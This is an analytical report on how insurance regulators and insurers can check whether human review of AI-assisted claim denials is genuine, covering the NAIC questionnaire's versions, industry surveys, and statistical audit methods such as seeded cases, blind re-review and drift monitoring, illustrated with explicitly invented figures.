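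The examiner can first check the directors' workload. Each director handled 300 cases in about 60 working days, or five a day. At 14 minutes per case, that takes a little over an hour a day, which is plausible if the staff lists show 40 directors who did this work. The examiner can also ask what happened in the 60 cases where nobody opened the record.

The better answer is also much more damaging to the company that gave it. If 9% of the 400 denials were wrong, the insurer was probably wrong to refuse care to about 970 patients in three months. The company that sent the first answer may have done worse, but it has admitted nothing. Confidentiality gives an insurer some reason to be candid with an examiner, but it also keeps patients from finding out what the insurer said.

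Insurers seem to give the first kind of answer more often. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that the most consistent answer he hears to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. He hears most of this in conversation and hasn't seen much written evidence. His impressions come from companies that choose to talk to him, not from a survey, but he meets many insurers and has no obvious reason to understate their controls.

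Imsirovic thinks a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. An insurer that can't find one has a problem, but a single example proves little when there are thousands of denials, since even inattentive reviewers will occasionally disagree with the software.

### High-risk models and their data

In Exhibit C, the insurer gives details of its high-risk models, including the version number, the vendor, the known limitations, the date of the last test and any action regulators have taken over the model. The version number would help an expert who later needed to rerun a decision.

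The insurer sets its own criteria for what counts as high risk, but Version 5.0 tells regulators to look at inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. A physician's review is a control, so the insurer can't justify a low rating for its nursing home software by pointing out that a physician makes the final decision.

However, the same version defines inherent risk as the risk "of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting". This wording comes from financial examinations and fits wrongful denials badly. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $16,000 nursing home stay and the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer saves money. The instructions for Exhibit C separately mention harm to consumers, so a model that contributes to such denials should still appear there, but an insurer that followed only the definition could reasonably omit it.

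Exhibit D lists 25 kinds of data, from weather and vehicle details to income, facial images and social media. The insurer marks which ones its models use and names any outside supplier. The answers could alert an examiner to an input that a customer would never suspect. The exhibit is hard for an insurer to complete when it uses a language model, because the companies that build these models often don't disclose their training data.

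### What insurers objected to

Eight trade associations complained about the process before the pilot began. At a February meeting, according to the minutes (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2026), the American Property Casualty Insurance Association called it unusual that companies could not choose whether to take part. AHIP, the trade association for health insurers, asked whether companies could omit vendors' names because of confidentiality agreements. A regulator replied that companies could discuss this with their examiners. Insurers also worried that several states would demand the same information, and ACLI asked for a rule letting insurers send one answer to all the states.

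The longest dispute was about generalized linear models, the family of regressions that includes the readable car insurance tariff. ACLI wanted to exclude them because regulators understand them and already review many of them. It said the European insurance authority, EIOPA, had found that the risks of these models come mainly from companies' governance and business practices rather than from the type of model.

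That finding supports keeping the models in scope at least as well as it supports leaving them out. Exhibit B is about governance, and if a readable model can do harm because a company chooses the wrong target or uses the result carelessly, an examiner needs to ask about those choices. ACLI's argument about duplicated work is stronger, since an examiner gains little by collecting a pricing formula that the same department has already reviewed.

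Definitions also caused trouble, with ACLI reporting that "material financial impact" had confused many companies and that it was unclear whether they should count models or whole systems. Regulators rewrote these definitions after the first months of the pilot. They also added an example in which examiners reviewing a company's claims might stop after Exhibit A if its use of AI turns out to have no bearing on claims.

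These findings concern the questionnaire, and the August minutes contain no figures on how many systems examiners found, how many denials people had actually reviewed or how often an insurer's answers failed to match its records. Houdek reported that the states had met almost weekly, and a Florida regulator called the process effective because of their close collaboration. The pilot has improved the questionnaire but has so far produced little public evidence about insurers' controls.

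### Version 7.0

By November the working group had received more than 20 further comment letters and produced version 7.0. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the changes, several of which directly address the weak answer. Examiners should now consider whether a reviewer is qualified to judge the tool's performance and has real authority to change a decision, whether overrides happen and the company documents them, and whether the company can show that its review process works, using measures such as override and escalation rates.

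This is much closer to a definition of human review than "human in the loop" is. But a careful reviewer and one who overrides cases at random can have the same override rate, so examiners would also have to compare the reviewer's decisions with an independent judgment of the same cases, as the invented insurer did with its 400 files.

Examiners are also more strongly encouraged to ask for documents that confirm what managers tell them. But the working group rejected proposals for a formal standard of evidence, and refers examiners to existing handbooks for deciding whether an interview is enough. Two states could therefore accept very different evidence for the same statement.

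Industry won several changes, including one that lets regulators leave out regressions, fixed rules and other predictive models on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. That reasoning works for a car insurance tariff but not for a regression that forecasts how long patients will stay in a nursing home, because such a model would not normally appear in a rate filing. The exclusion is optional, so a regulator can still ask about models like this.

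The working group also dropped a question on testing for "proxy relationships", presumably inputs that stand in for a characteristic such as race. Exhibit D now covers only the data in high-risk models. However, prior authorization is now a named example of a direct effect on consumers, and examiners can ask how an insurer learns that a vendor has changed a model. Regulators refused to limit the definition of an adverse impact to unlawful acts, so it could include a lawful premium increase.

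The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting of November 14 to 17, 2026. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in Dallas. Legal 500's article, dated the day after the meeting ended, still describes adoption as a plan, so the result is unconfirmed. Even if members approved the supplement, each state can choose whether to use it.

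### What insurers say in surveys

Examinations cover a few companies in depth, while surveys cover many companies briefly. Between 2022 and 2025 the NAIC published surveys of four kinds of insurer, which groups of states had sent mostly to larger companies:

| Insurers | Published | Companies that answered | Reported AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | December 2022 | 193 | 88% used it, planned to, or planned to explore it |
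| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% used it, planned to, or planned to explore it |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% used it, planned to, or planned to explore it |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 84% used it |

The first three percentages include companies that had only thought about trying AI, so they can't be compared directly with the figure for health insurers. They are also old for a field that changes this quickly. Any such figure also depends on what a company counts as AI. For example, an insurer with nine regressions, two tree ensembles and a language model would list 12 models under version 5.0 of the supplement, but only three under version 7.0 if an examiner excluded regressions.

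In its surveys, the NAIC also asked about governance and whether models made decisions, recommended them or only informed them. Most health insurers said they had principles for governing AI. Such answers help identify companies with no written policy, but they do not show whether staff at other companies follow the policies they have.

The percentage of companies that report human review of denials can mislead even when every survey answer is true. Suppose nine small insurers have a person properly review every denial, while a tenth, which issues 80% of all denials, reviews none. The survey would show human review at 90% of companies, but only 20% of denials would have been reviewed.

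European supervisors have found similarly wide use of AI. EIOPA reported in 2024 that half of the non-life insurers and about a quarter of the life insurers it surveyed already used it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 banks, insurers and other firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), and asked more about human involvement. Of the insurers, 95% used AI. Across all firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only 2% as fully autonomous.

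The 2% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it comes from firms' descriptions of how they designed their systems. A system that sends every denial to a physician is not fully autonomous, even if she approves 50 at a time. The British survey is more informative about explanation. Although 81% of firms that used AI said they applied some method of explaining it, often Shapley values, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The second figure is probably more trustworthy than most self-reports, since firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance. It also suggests that a company can have an explanation tool without understanding its model.

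California's insurance department is now running its own survey of insurers, consumers and researchers and plans a public workshop on December 15, 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

### What doctors think insurers are doing

In December 2024 the American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 practising physicians about prior authorization, and 61% were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials or would increase them.

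Physicians have an interest in the answer because denials take up their time and reduce their income, and the association campaigns against prior authorization. Physicians also usually see only the request they sent and the letter they got back, so they usually can't tell whether a quick refusal with a vague reason came from software, a hurried medical director or a clerk applying a fixed rule. The survey is good evidence that physicians distrust the process, but it can't show how often AI caused a denial.

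Surveys could get more useful facts from doctors by asking about things doctors can observe. For example, a survey could ask doctors who called to dispute a denial whether the physician who signed it had the therapy notes in front of her and could say what was in them.

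## How an organisation can show that it checks for failures

A doctor who phones about a denial can find out whether a physician read that patient's therapy notes. An insurer may have to show an examiner, a court or its own board that its physicians read the notes in thousands of cases, and that it would notice if they stopped. It can't assemble most of that evidence afterwards, so it has to decide what to record and test before it starts using the software.

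The next example, again with invented figures, is an insurer much like the one that gave the examiner the stronger answer. Its software approves the clear requests for continued nursing home care and recommends denial in 12,000 cases a quarter. Its 40 medical directors deny 10,800 of those cases.

### The decision record

For each case, the insurer needs a record of what the software and the medical director knew at the time. One patient's record might look like this:

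| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case number; decided at 10:42 on March 17 |
| Inputs | "Walks unaided", memory score, age and so on, each with its source and date |
| Model | Forecasting model 3.2; the language model that wrote the summary, with its exact version, settings and instructions |
| Output | 16.6 days; "recommend denial"; full text of the summary |
| Rules | Medicare guideline and plan policy in force that day |
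| Material viewed | Each document the director opened, when and for how long |
| Reviewer | Name, specialty and licence |
| Decision and reasons | Denied; needs help only with washing and dressing |
| Aftermath | Letter, appeal, result and any correction |

If the patient's lawyer challenges the decision two years later, an analyst can load model 3.2 and run it on the stored inputs. It returns 16.6 days again, so the record matches the model. The analyst then compares the inputs with the chart and finds an error about the patient's use of a walking frame, which a nurse corrected on March 19. With the correct entry, the forecast is 21 days. The viewing log shows that the director read the summary and one therapy note but never opened the nursing notes, which describe daily wound care.

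The record has revealed two failures. The software had a wrong fact, and the director missed the fact that entitled the patient to coverage.

Knight claims in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most health plans can produce a log entry and the current grounds for a denial, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood when the claim was denied. She wrote for a vendor, CureIS Healthcare, and gives no figures. Her list of what to preserve is still useful because it includes details that matter in payment disputes, such as the patient's eligibility, the provider's contract and the rate table. Black Book Market Research's *Healthcare AI Governance Readiness And Hidden Work Benchmark* (2026) also recommends logging whether the user accepted, modified or rejected the output, and what happened next.

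The system should add corrections as new entries and keep the old ones, since nobody can rely on a record that staff can rewrite. The insurer also has to keep the text a language model produced, since it may not be able to generate the same text again. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for a case like Lokken, in which lawyers are still asking about denials from 2022.

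### Evidence that the review was real

Time per case is easy to measure. Even if the median review takes 14 minutes, some may take ten seconds, so the insurer should also report how many took under two minutes and whether longer files took longer to review. If directors spend as much time on a 20-page file as on a 300-page file, they are probably not reading all of the longer one. A director can inflate her recorded time by leaving a file open while she answers email. A quick review can also be a good one, for example when the first page shows that the patient needs daily injections and should be covered.

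The log of opened documents is less likely to mislead by accident, but a director can still open every document without reading it. If software chose the documents, the selection may also mislead a director who reads it carefully. It helps to compare the log with the documents that independent physicians later consider decisive. If an audit finds that the nursing notes decided 40 cases but directors opened them in only 12 of those, the insurer knows to show directors the nursing notes.

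The override rate is probably the figure that people most often misread. Two departments could each override 2% of 1,000 recommended denials:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong denials issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor model, idle reviewers | 200 | 20 | 2% | 180 |

Comparing individual directors is more informative. If each handles 300 cases a quarter and the average override rate is 10%, a typical director overrides 30, and chance would put most of them between 20 and 40. If the insurer assigns cases at random, a director with six overrides needs a closer look. Otherwise, she may just have had clearer cases.

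A director may disagree with the software more often than she overrides it, because overriding can take more work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless after an AI has flagged it as suspicious. To overrule the AI, the doctor has to document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and reassure the patient. An insurer can partly offset this extra work by requiring equally detailed reasons from directors who agree with the software. It should not set a minimum override rate, because directors would meet it by overturning easy cases.

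Reasons that a director wrote before seeing the output are better evidence, since she can't have copied them from it. The insurer could require them in a random tenth of cases, or 1,200 a quarter. Suppose the directors initially favour approval in 240 of these and change 150 to denials after seeing the recommendation. If independent physicians think that 100 of those 150 patients qualified, the software is leading the directors to reverse correct decisions. But a director can type "does not meet criteria" in every box, and she may have read a coordinator's note that repeats the forecast. Recording an early answer can also make her stick to it when the software is right.

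The software can also record its recommendation without showing it, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. If directors deny 90% of cases when they see the recommendation and 75% of similar cases when they don't, seeing it changes about 15 decisions in 100. The organisation still has to check whether those changes make the decisions better or worse.

Logs don't cover everything a real review requires. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A similar list by Sterz and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues use, also requires reviewers to be in control of themselves, for instance not exhausted, and to want to do the job properly. An insurer could document authority with its pay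 rules and with cases in which a director's disagreement stood against a manager's wishes. Confidential interviews would probably reveal more about exhaustion and motivation than any log.

### Cases with known answers

Airports test security screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. An insurer can test its directors in a similar way. It takes closed cases in which several independent physicians agreed that the patient qualified for coverage, and changes the names and dates. It then attaches a wrong recommendation to deny and places these "seeded" cases in the ordinary queue. The directors know that such cases exist but not which ones they are. The system has to intercept each decision on a seeded case so that no letter goes out.

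If the directors catch 20 of 50 wrong recommendations, their detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that they miss at least four in ten errors. It would need about 370 cases to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. With 50 cases spread over 40 directors, the insurer would learn almost nothing about any individual director.

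Even a small test can show where reviews fail. Suppose the error was visible in the software's summary in 20 of the cases, and the directors caught 17. In the other 30, the summary left out a note that supported coverage, and they caught three. More training in sceptical reading would not help much in those 30 cases, because the directors never saw the note. The insurer needs to fix the summary or show the directors the underlying records.

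The test should include correct recommendations as well, or a director who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If c is the share of wrong recommendations that directors reject, f the share of right ones they reject and o their ordinary override rate, then the share of all recommendations that are wrong, p, follows from

o = p × c + (1 − p) × f, so p = (o − f) / (c − f)

If the directors override 10% of recommendations, detect 40% of the wrong ones and reject 2% of the right ones, p is about 21%, and they would let through about 1,500 wrong denials a quarter. That estimate rises to about 3,000 at the lower end of the confidence interval for the detection rate and falls to about 800 at the upper end. The override rate is almost uninformative alone, but can be combined with the other two rates to give a rough estimate of harm.

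The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. A manager who wants a good score can choose easy cases, and directors may recognise a file with odd dates and warn each other. Outside physicians should therefore write the cases and replace them often. They should also keep the cases rare, since directors who expect an error in every tenth file will read more carefully than usual.

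### Blind re-review

To find real errors, the insurer has to review real decisions. Someone outside the claims department randomly selects 300 of the quarter's 10,800 denials, whether or not they were appealed. Independent physicians then judge each case from the records available when the decision was made, without seeing the software's output or the director's decision. Mixing in some approved cases keeps the physicians from assuming that every file is a denial. Two physicians read each file separately, and a third settles disagreements.

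If the reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300 denials, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all its denials were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For any sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The insurer could therefore still be wrongly refusing up to about 108 patients a quarter.

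Three errors in 300 give an estimated error rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 20 and 310 patients. The insurer should reopen the three cases it found, then search its decision records for others with the same fault.

The physicians who do the re-review also make mistakes. If they recognise only two-thirds of wrong denials and find none in 300 files, the upper limit is 1.5% instead of 1%. The insurer can estimate the share they recognise by adding cases with known answers to the files they review. It should also publish how often the two readers disagreed. If they differ on 15% of files, many denials are debatable, and an error rate of 3% depends heavily on how the third physician settles close cases. Counting clearly wrong denials separately from debatable ones would make the result easier to interpret.

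An organisation can most easily get a flattering result by leaving cases out of the pool it checks. A pool of only medical-necessity denials omits requests that were mistakenly refused for "missing documentation". It also omits requests that families withdrew after a coordinator told them the request would fail.

### Drift, differences between groups and the power to stop

A tool can get worse after it passes these tests. Hospitals change how they write notes, patients change and vendors update models. *Evaluation and Monitoring* says that when an institution finally notices a decline, it rarely knows how long the model had been below its required standard or how many people were affected. An insurer can use decision records to find the date when the model fell below that standard.

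The insurer can also watch for sudden changes. Suppose the software normally recommends denial in 20% of about 4,600 requests a week. Chance alone would keep the weekly figure between about 19% and 21% in 95% of weeks, so a rise to 24% needs an explanation. The cause may be harmless, such as a new hospital that sends many doubtful requests. An insurer that tracks 20 such measures and investigates every one outside its 95% range will get about one false alarm a week. Making the ranges 50% wider would reduce this to around three a year, but the insurer would take longer to notice small problems.

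Stable figures don't prove that the tool is right, and for length-of-stay forecasts even accuracy can mislead. If coverage ends on the day the software predicts, many patients will go home that day because they can't afford to stay. The forecast will then look more accurate the more strictly the insurer enforces it. The insurer has to check the forecast against discharge dates and also, through the blind re-review, against what patients needed.

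A sample that is large enough overall may include too few people from a particular group. If only 30 of the 300 patients were over 80 and lived alone, finding no errors among them would only rule out an error rate above about 10%. The insurer could instead sample 300 denials from that group and 300 from everyone else. If 18 of the group's denials and 6 of the others were wrong, the error rates would be 6% and 2%, and the true gap would probably lie between 1 and 7 percentage points. Comparing denial rates wouldn't have revealed this, because patients in the group could be denied less often even though a larger share of their denials were wrong.

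The insurer should decide in advance what result will stop the system. For example, it might suspend the software's recommendations if a re-review finds eight or more clear errors in a sample of 300. If the true error rate were 1%, about one sample in 80 or 90 would reach that threshold by chance. At 5%, about 98% of samples would reach it. At 3%, about a third would not, so the insurer should also combine results over several quarters.

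The insurer has to specify what stopping the software involves. For example, the software could go on approving clear cases while every other request goes to a medical director with no recommendation attached. A named person should be able to order this without permission from anyone whose budget depends on the denials, and the insurer needs enough directors on call to handle the extra work. NIST, the federal standards institute, advises organisations to document how much risk they will tolerate and to adjust this as monitoring results come in. Adjusting the limit is sensible, but an insurer that raises it from eight errors to twelve the week after finding nine should have to explain why.

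Finally, the insurer keeps a log of failures that records when and how it found each one, which patients the failure affected, what the insurer changed and who checked that the change worked. Suppose the log shows that a re-review in April found that summaries were leaving out therapy notes, and that staff then searched the decision records for that version of the summary, reopened 600 denials and reversed 70. An examiner can verify each of those steps. An empty log after several thousand denials is a bad sign, and so is one in which every entry began with a patient's complaint.

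### A sepsis alert and a car insurance tariff

A hospital can check a sepsis model against patients' medical records, which come closer to a known answer than anything an insurer has. A patient who never triggered an alert is the equivalent of an unappealed denial. In the Michigan study of the first Epic model, 5.4% of stays without an alert involved sepsis, so a hospital could have found about 16 missed cases in a few weeks by reviewing the charts from a random sample of 300 such stays.

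Alerts also change the outcomes the hospital is trying to measure. If an early alert leads to antibiotics that stop an infection from becoming sepsis, the hospital's records will show a false alarm. The hospital gets a cleaner comparison if it first runs the model without showing staff the alerts. Planting fictional patients on a ward could distract nurses from real ones, so tests of the staff belong in a simulator. Making staff write a reason for every alert they ignore would take time from patients, and the hospital would learn nearly as much by examining a sample of ignored alerts. The hospital needs a substitute, such as a screening checklist, before it switches off an alert that nurses rely on.

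*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI (2026)* notes that regulators and hospitals do some of the governance, but much of it falls to the clinician in the room. She can't run checks like these herself.

In car insurance nobody reviews individual quotes, so the evidence has to come from the tariff and the people who approved it. The record for each quote contains the inputs, the tariff version, every factor and the price. A second team can write its own calculator from the filed tariff and recalculate 10,000 premiums, which should match the recorded prices to the cent. This test finds programming errors but not incorrect customer information. To check that information, the insurer could contact 300 random customers and confirm details such as mileage and past lapses in coverage.

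In pricing, real review means actuaries question the model before they file it. The insurer should keep a record of the factors the data indicated, the factors the actuaries selected, and their reasons for any difference. It could test the actuaries by giving them a draft with a planted fault, such as an inflated area factor.

Drift takes longer to detect because claims are rare. An insurer that receives five claims a year per 100 cars expects 500 from 10,000 cars, but chance alone could move that total by 9% in either direction. The insurer might need more than a year of data to notice that customers in one town pay 10% too much. It also can't always withdraw a bad tariff at once, because it must charge the rates it has filed. It should have a simpler approved tariff ready and be prepared to refund customers.

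### What the published guidance adds

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition of health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025. It is the closest thing US hospitals have to a common standard. It recommends that hospitals name the people responsible for monitoring, test tools regularly, check for bias on local data and report failures to leadership and vendors. It also recommends that hospitals share safety incidents confidentially through an independent body, which would help detect rare failures that no single hospital sees often enough to recognise.

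Joint Commission and CHAI set no sample sizes, detection rates or thresholds for switching a tool off, and they describe tests of the tools but not of the people who review them. They advise closer checks on tools that drive clinical decisions and only periodic ones on tools that help with administrative tasks. They list prior authorization as an administrative service, but a denial can keep a patient out of a nursing home, so an organisation that relied on the label would check prior authorization tools too rarely. Their other criterion, how much harm the tool could do if it performed badly, is a better guide.

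In May 2026, CHAI (2026) published eight playbooks with more detailed controls, including some for managing vendors. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification for organisations, which does not validate individual tools (*Fierce Healthcare's Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). *Baker Donelson's AI Governance in Health Care* suggests that a certificate could serve as independently validated evidence in litigation. A certificate might help a hospital show that it had a reasonable system, but it would not show that anyone reviewed a particular patient's case.

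Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, an outside certifier can confirm that an organisation assesses risks, carries out internal audits and corrects problems. But the organisation chooses its own objectives, so two certified insurers could tolerate very different rates of wrongful claim denials.

The FDA requires manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device to report deaths and serious injuries that the software may have caused or contributed to. This works badly for silent failures, because someone first has to suspect that the software played a part. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public for ideas on measuring how AI devices perform after release, which suggests it had no settled method. None of this covers insurers' forecasts, which the FDA is unlikely to regulate.

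NIST reached a similar conclusion about AI monitoring in general. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods. How people interact with these systems took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the subject is underexplored. One participant was unsure what an organisation should do once it detects an anomaly. Without an accepted test for its review process, an insurer would have to explain why its own test is a good one.

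Doctors disagree about how much to expect from human review. In a *Lancet* viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues describe it as more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because clinicians lack the time to question what they are shown. They want to give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object that relying on clinicians shifts responsibility from developers to doctors.

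The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to strengthen physician review. In June 2026 it adopted policies that oppose letting AI replace physicians in coverage decisions, and decided to campaign for annual audits of AI review tools, with extra audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines. *AMA's The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine (2026)*, published that August, makes a broader case for physicians' continuing role. *Axios' Doctors argue their role in the age of AI (2026)* reports that the AMA insists people must stay in the loop. Advisory Board (2026) contrasts this with the recent JAMA argument that keeping people in the loop can make performance worse.

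An insurer could settle much of this disagreement for its own tool. When it compares the errors of directors who see the recommendation with those of directors who don't, it can also count the errors the software would have made alone. If the directors with the software do no better than the software alone, the insurer should redesign the review. It can't drop the directors where the law requires a physician, and a physician who adds nothing doesn't protect the patient. The AMA's audits would be far more useful if they included this comparison, because an audit of the tool alone can't show whether physicians catch its mistakes.

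### Cost, contracts and outside auditors

The checks are feasible for an insurer of this size. If two physicians each spend half an hour per file on 300 files a quarter, the re-review takes 300 hours. The directors already spend about 2,800 hours on their 12,000 cases, so the re-review adds roughly 11%. The cost of storing the records and hiring people who can analyse them is harder to estimate. Rao and colleagues list money, computing and the difficulty of finding qualified staff among the main barriers.

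A small clinic may have only 60 relevant decisions in a year rather than 300, but it can examine all of them, which removes sampling error. Clinics that use the same tool could also pool their results. The first steps suggested in slides on the website of CHCANYS, the association of New York's community health centres, include appointing a lead person and defining who can override the software. Those steps cost little, and without them nobody has the job of acting on a bad result.

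Many of the checks depend on the vendor. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to discuss who is responsible for monitoring before they sign a contract, to ask whether the vendor will test the tool on a local sample, and to arrange a way to learn about model updates. An insurer should go further and require the vendor to keep old versions available for as long as someone could sue over a decision. It also needs the right to run planted cases, to give auditors and courts the records they need, and to stop using the tool without a penalty. If the vendor refuses, the insurer can still store every output and test the results, but it can't rerun an old decision.

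An outside audit is worth more than an internal one only if the auditor receives the full list of requests, draws the sample and obtains the records directly. If the insurer picks the files, the auditor could report accurately on a misleading sample. Payment by the insurer also creates a conflict of interest, since an auditor that finds many errors may not get next year's contract. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor or carrying out the audit itself. *Texas Medical Association's AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that a 2025 Texas law lets the state's insurance department audit health plans' use of AI in deciding whether care is necessary.

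### Audits as evidence in court

An insurer that measures its error rate creates a record that plaintiffs would want to obtain. The law firm McGuireWoods advises policyholders who sue over wrongful denials to seek information about insurers' AI tools, and the Lokken court ordered UnitedHealth to produce its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an insurer not to look for errors, or to do so only through lawyers.

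Legal protection for audits is patchy. Attorney-client privilege can cover a report that a company commissions to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, such as how long a director spent on a file. A 2005 federal law protects certain safety analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but it generally doesn't cover insurers' coverage decisions. A few states, including Illinois and Oregon, protect some internal insurance audits, though a federal court deciding a claim under federal law doesn't have to apply those protections. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove fault, but many courts admit the investigation that led to the repair.

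Privilege also limits how a company can use an audit. The company usually can't present the favourable parts to show that its reviews work while withholding the rest, so if it wants to use the audit as evidence, it has to let the other side read it. One compromise is to treat the decision records, planted cases and quarterly samples as ordinary business records, and to involve lawyers separately when a particular failure raises a legal question.

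Avoiding audits also protects an insurer less than it seems to. Plaintiffs' experts can sample the files that a court orders it to produce and work out the error rate themselves. Lawmakers could encourage honest audits by reducing penalties for insurers that report and correct errors promptly, as long as the affected patients still learn of the mistake and get their money. Without such a rule, the insurer's response to the audit matters most. If an audit finds three wrong denials in 300 and the insurer does nothing, the audit proves that it knew about the errors, whereas its lawyers may be willing to show a jury the whole file if it paid those patients and reopened similar cases.
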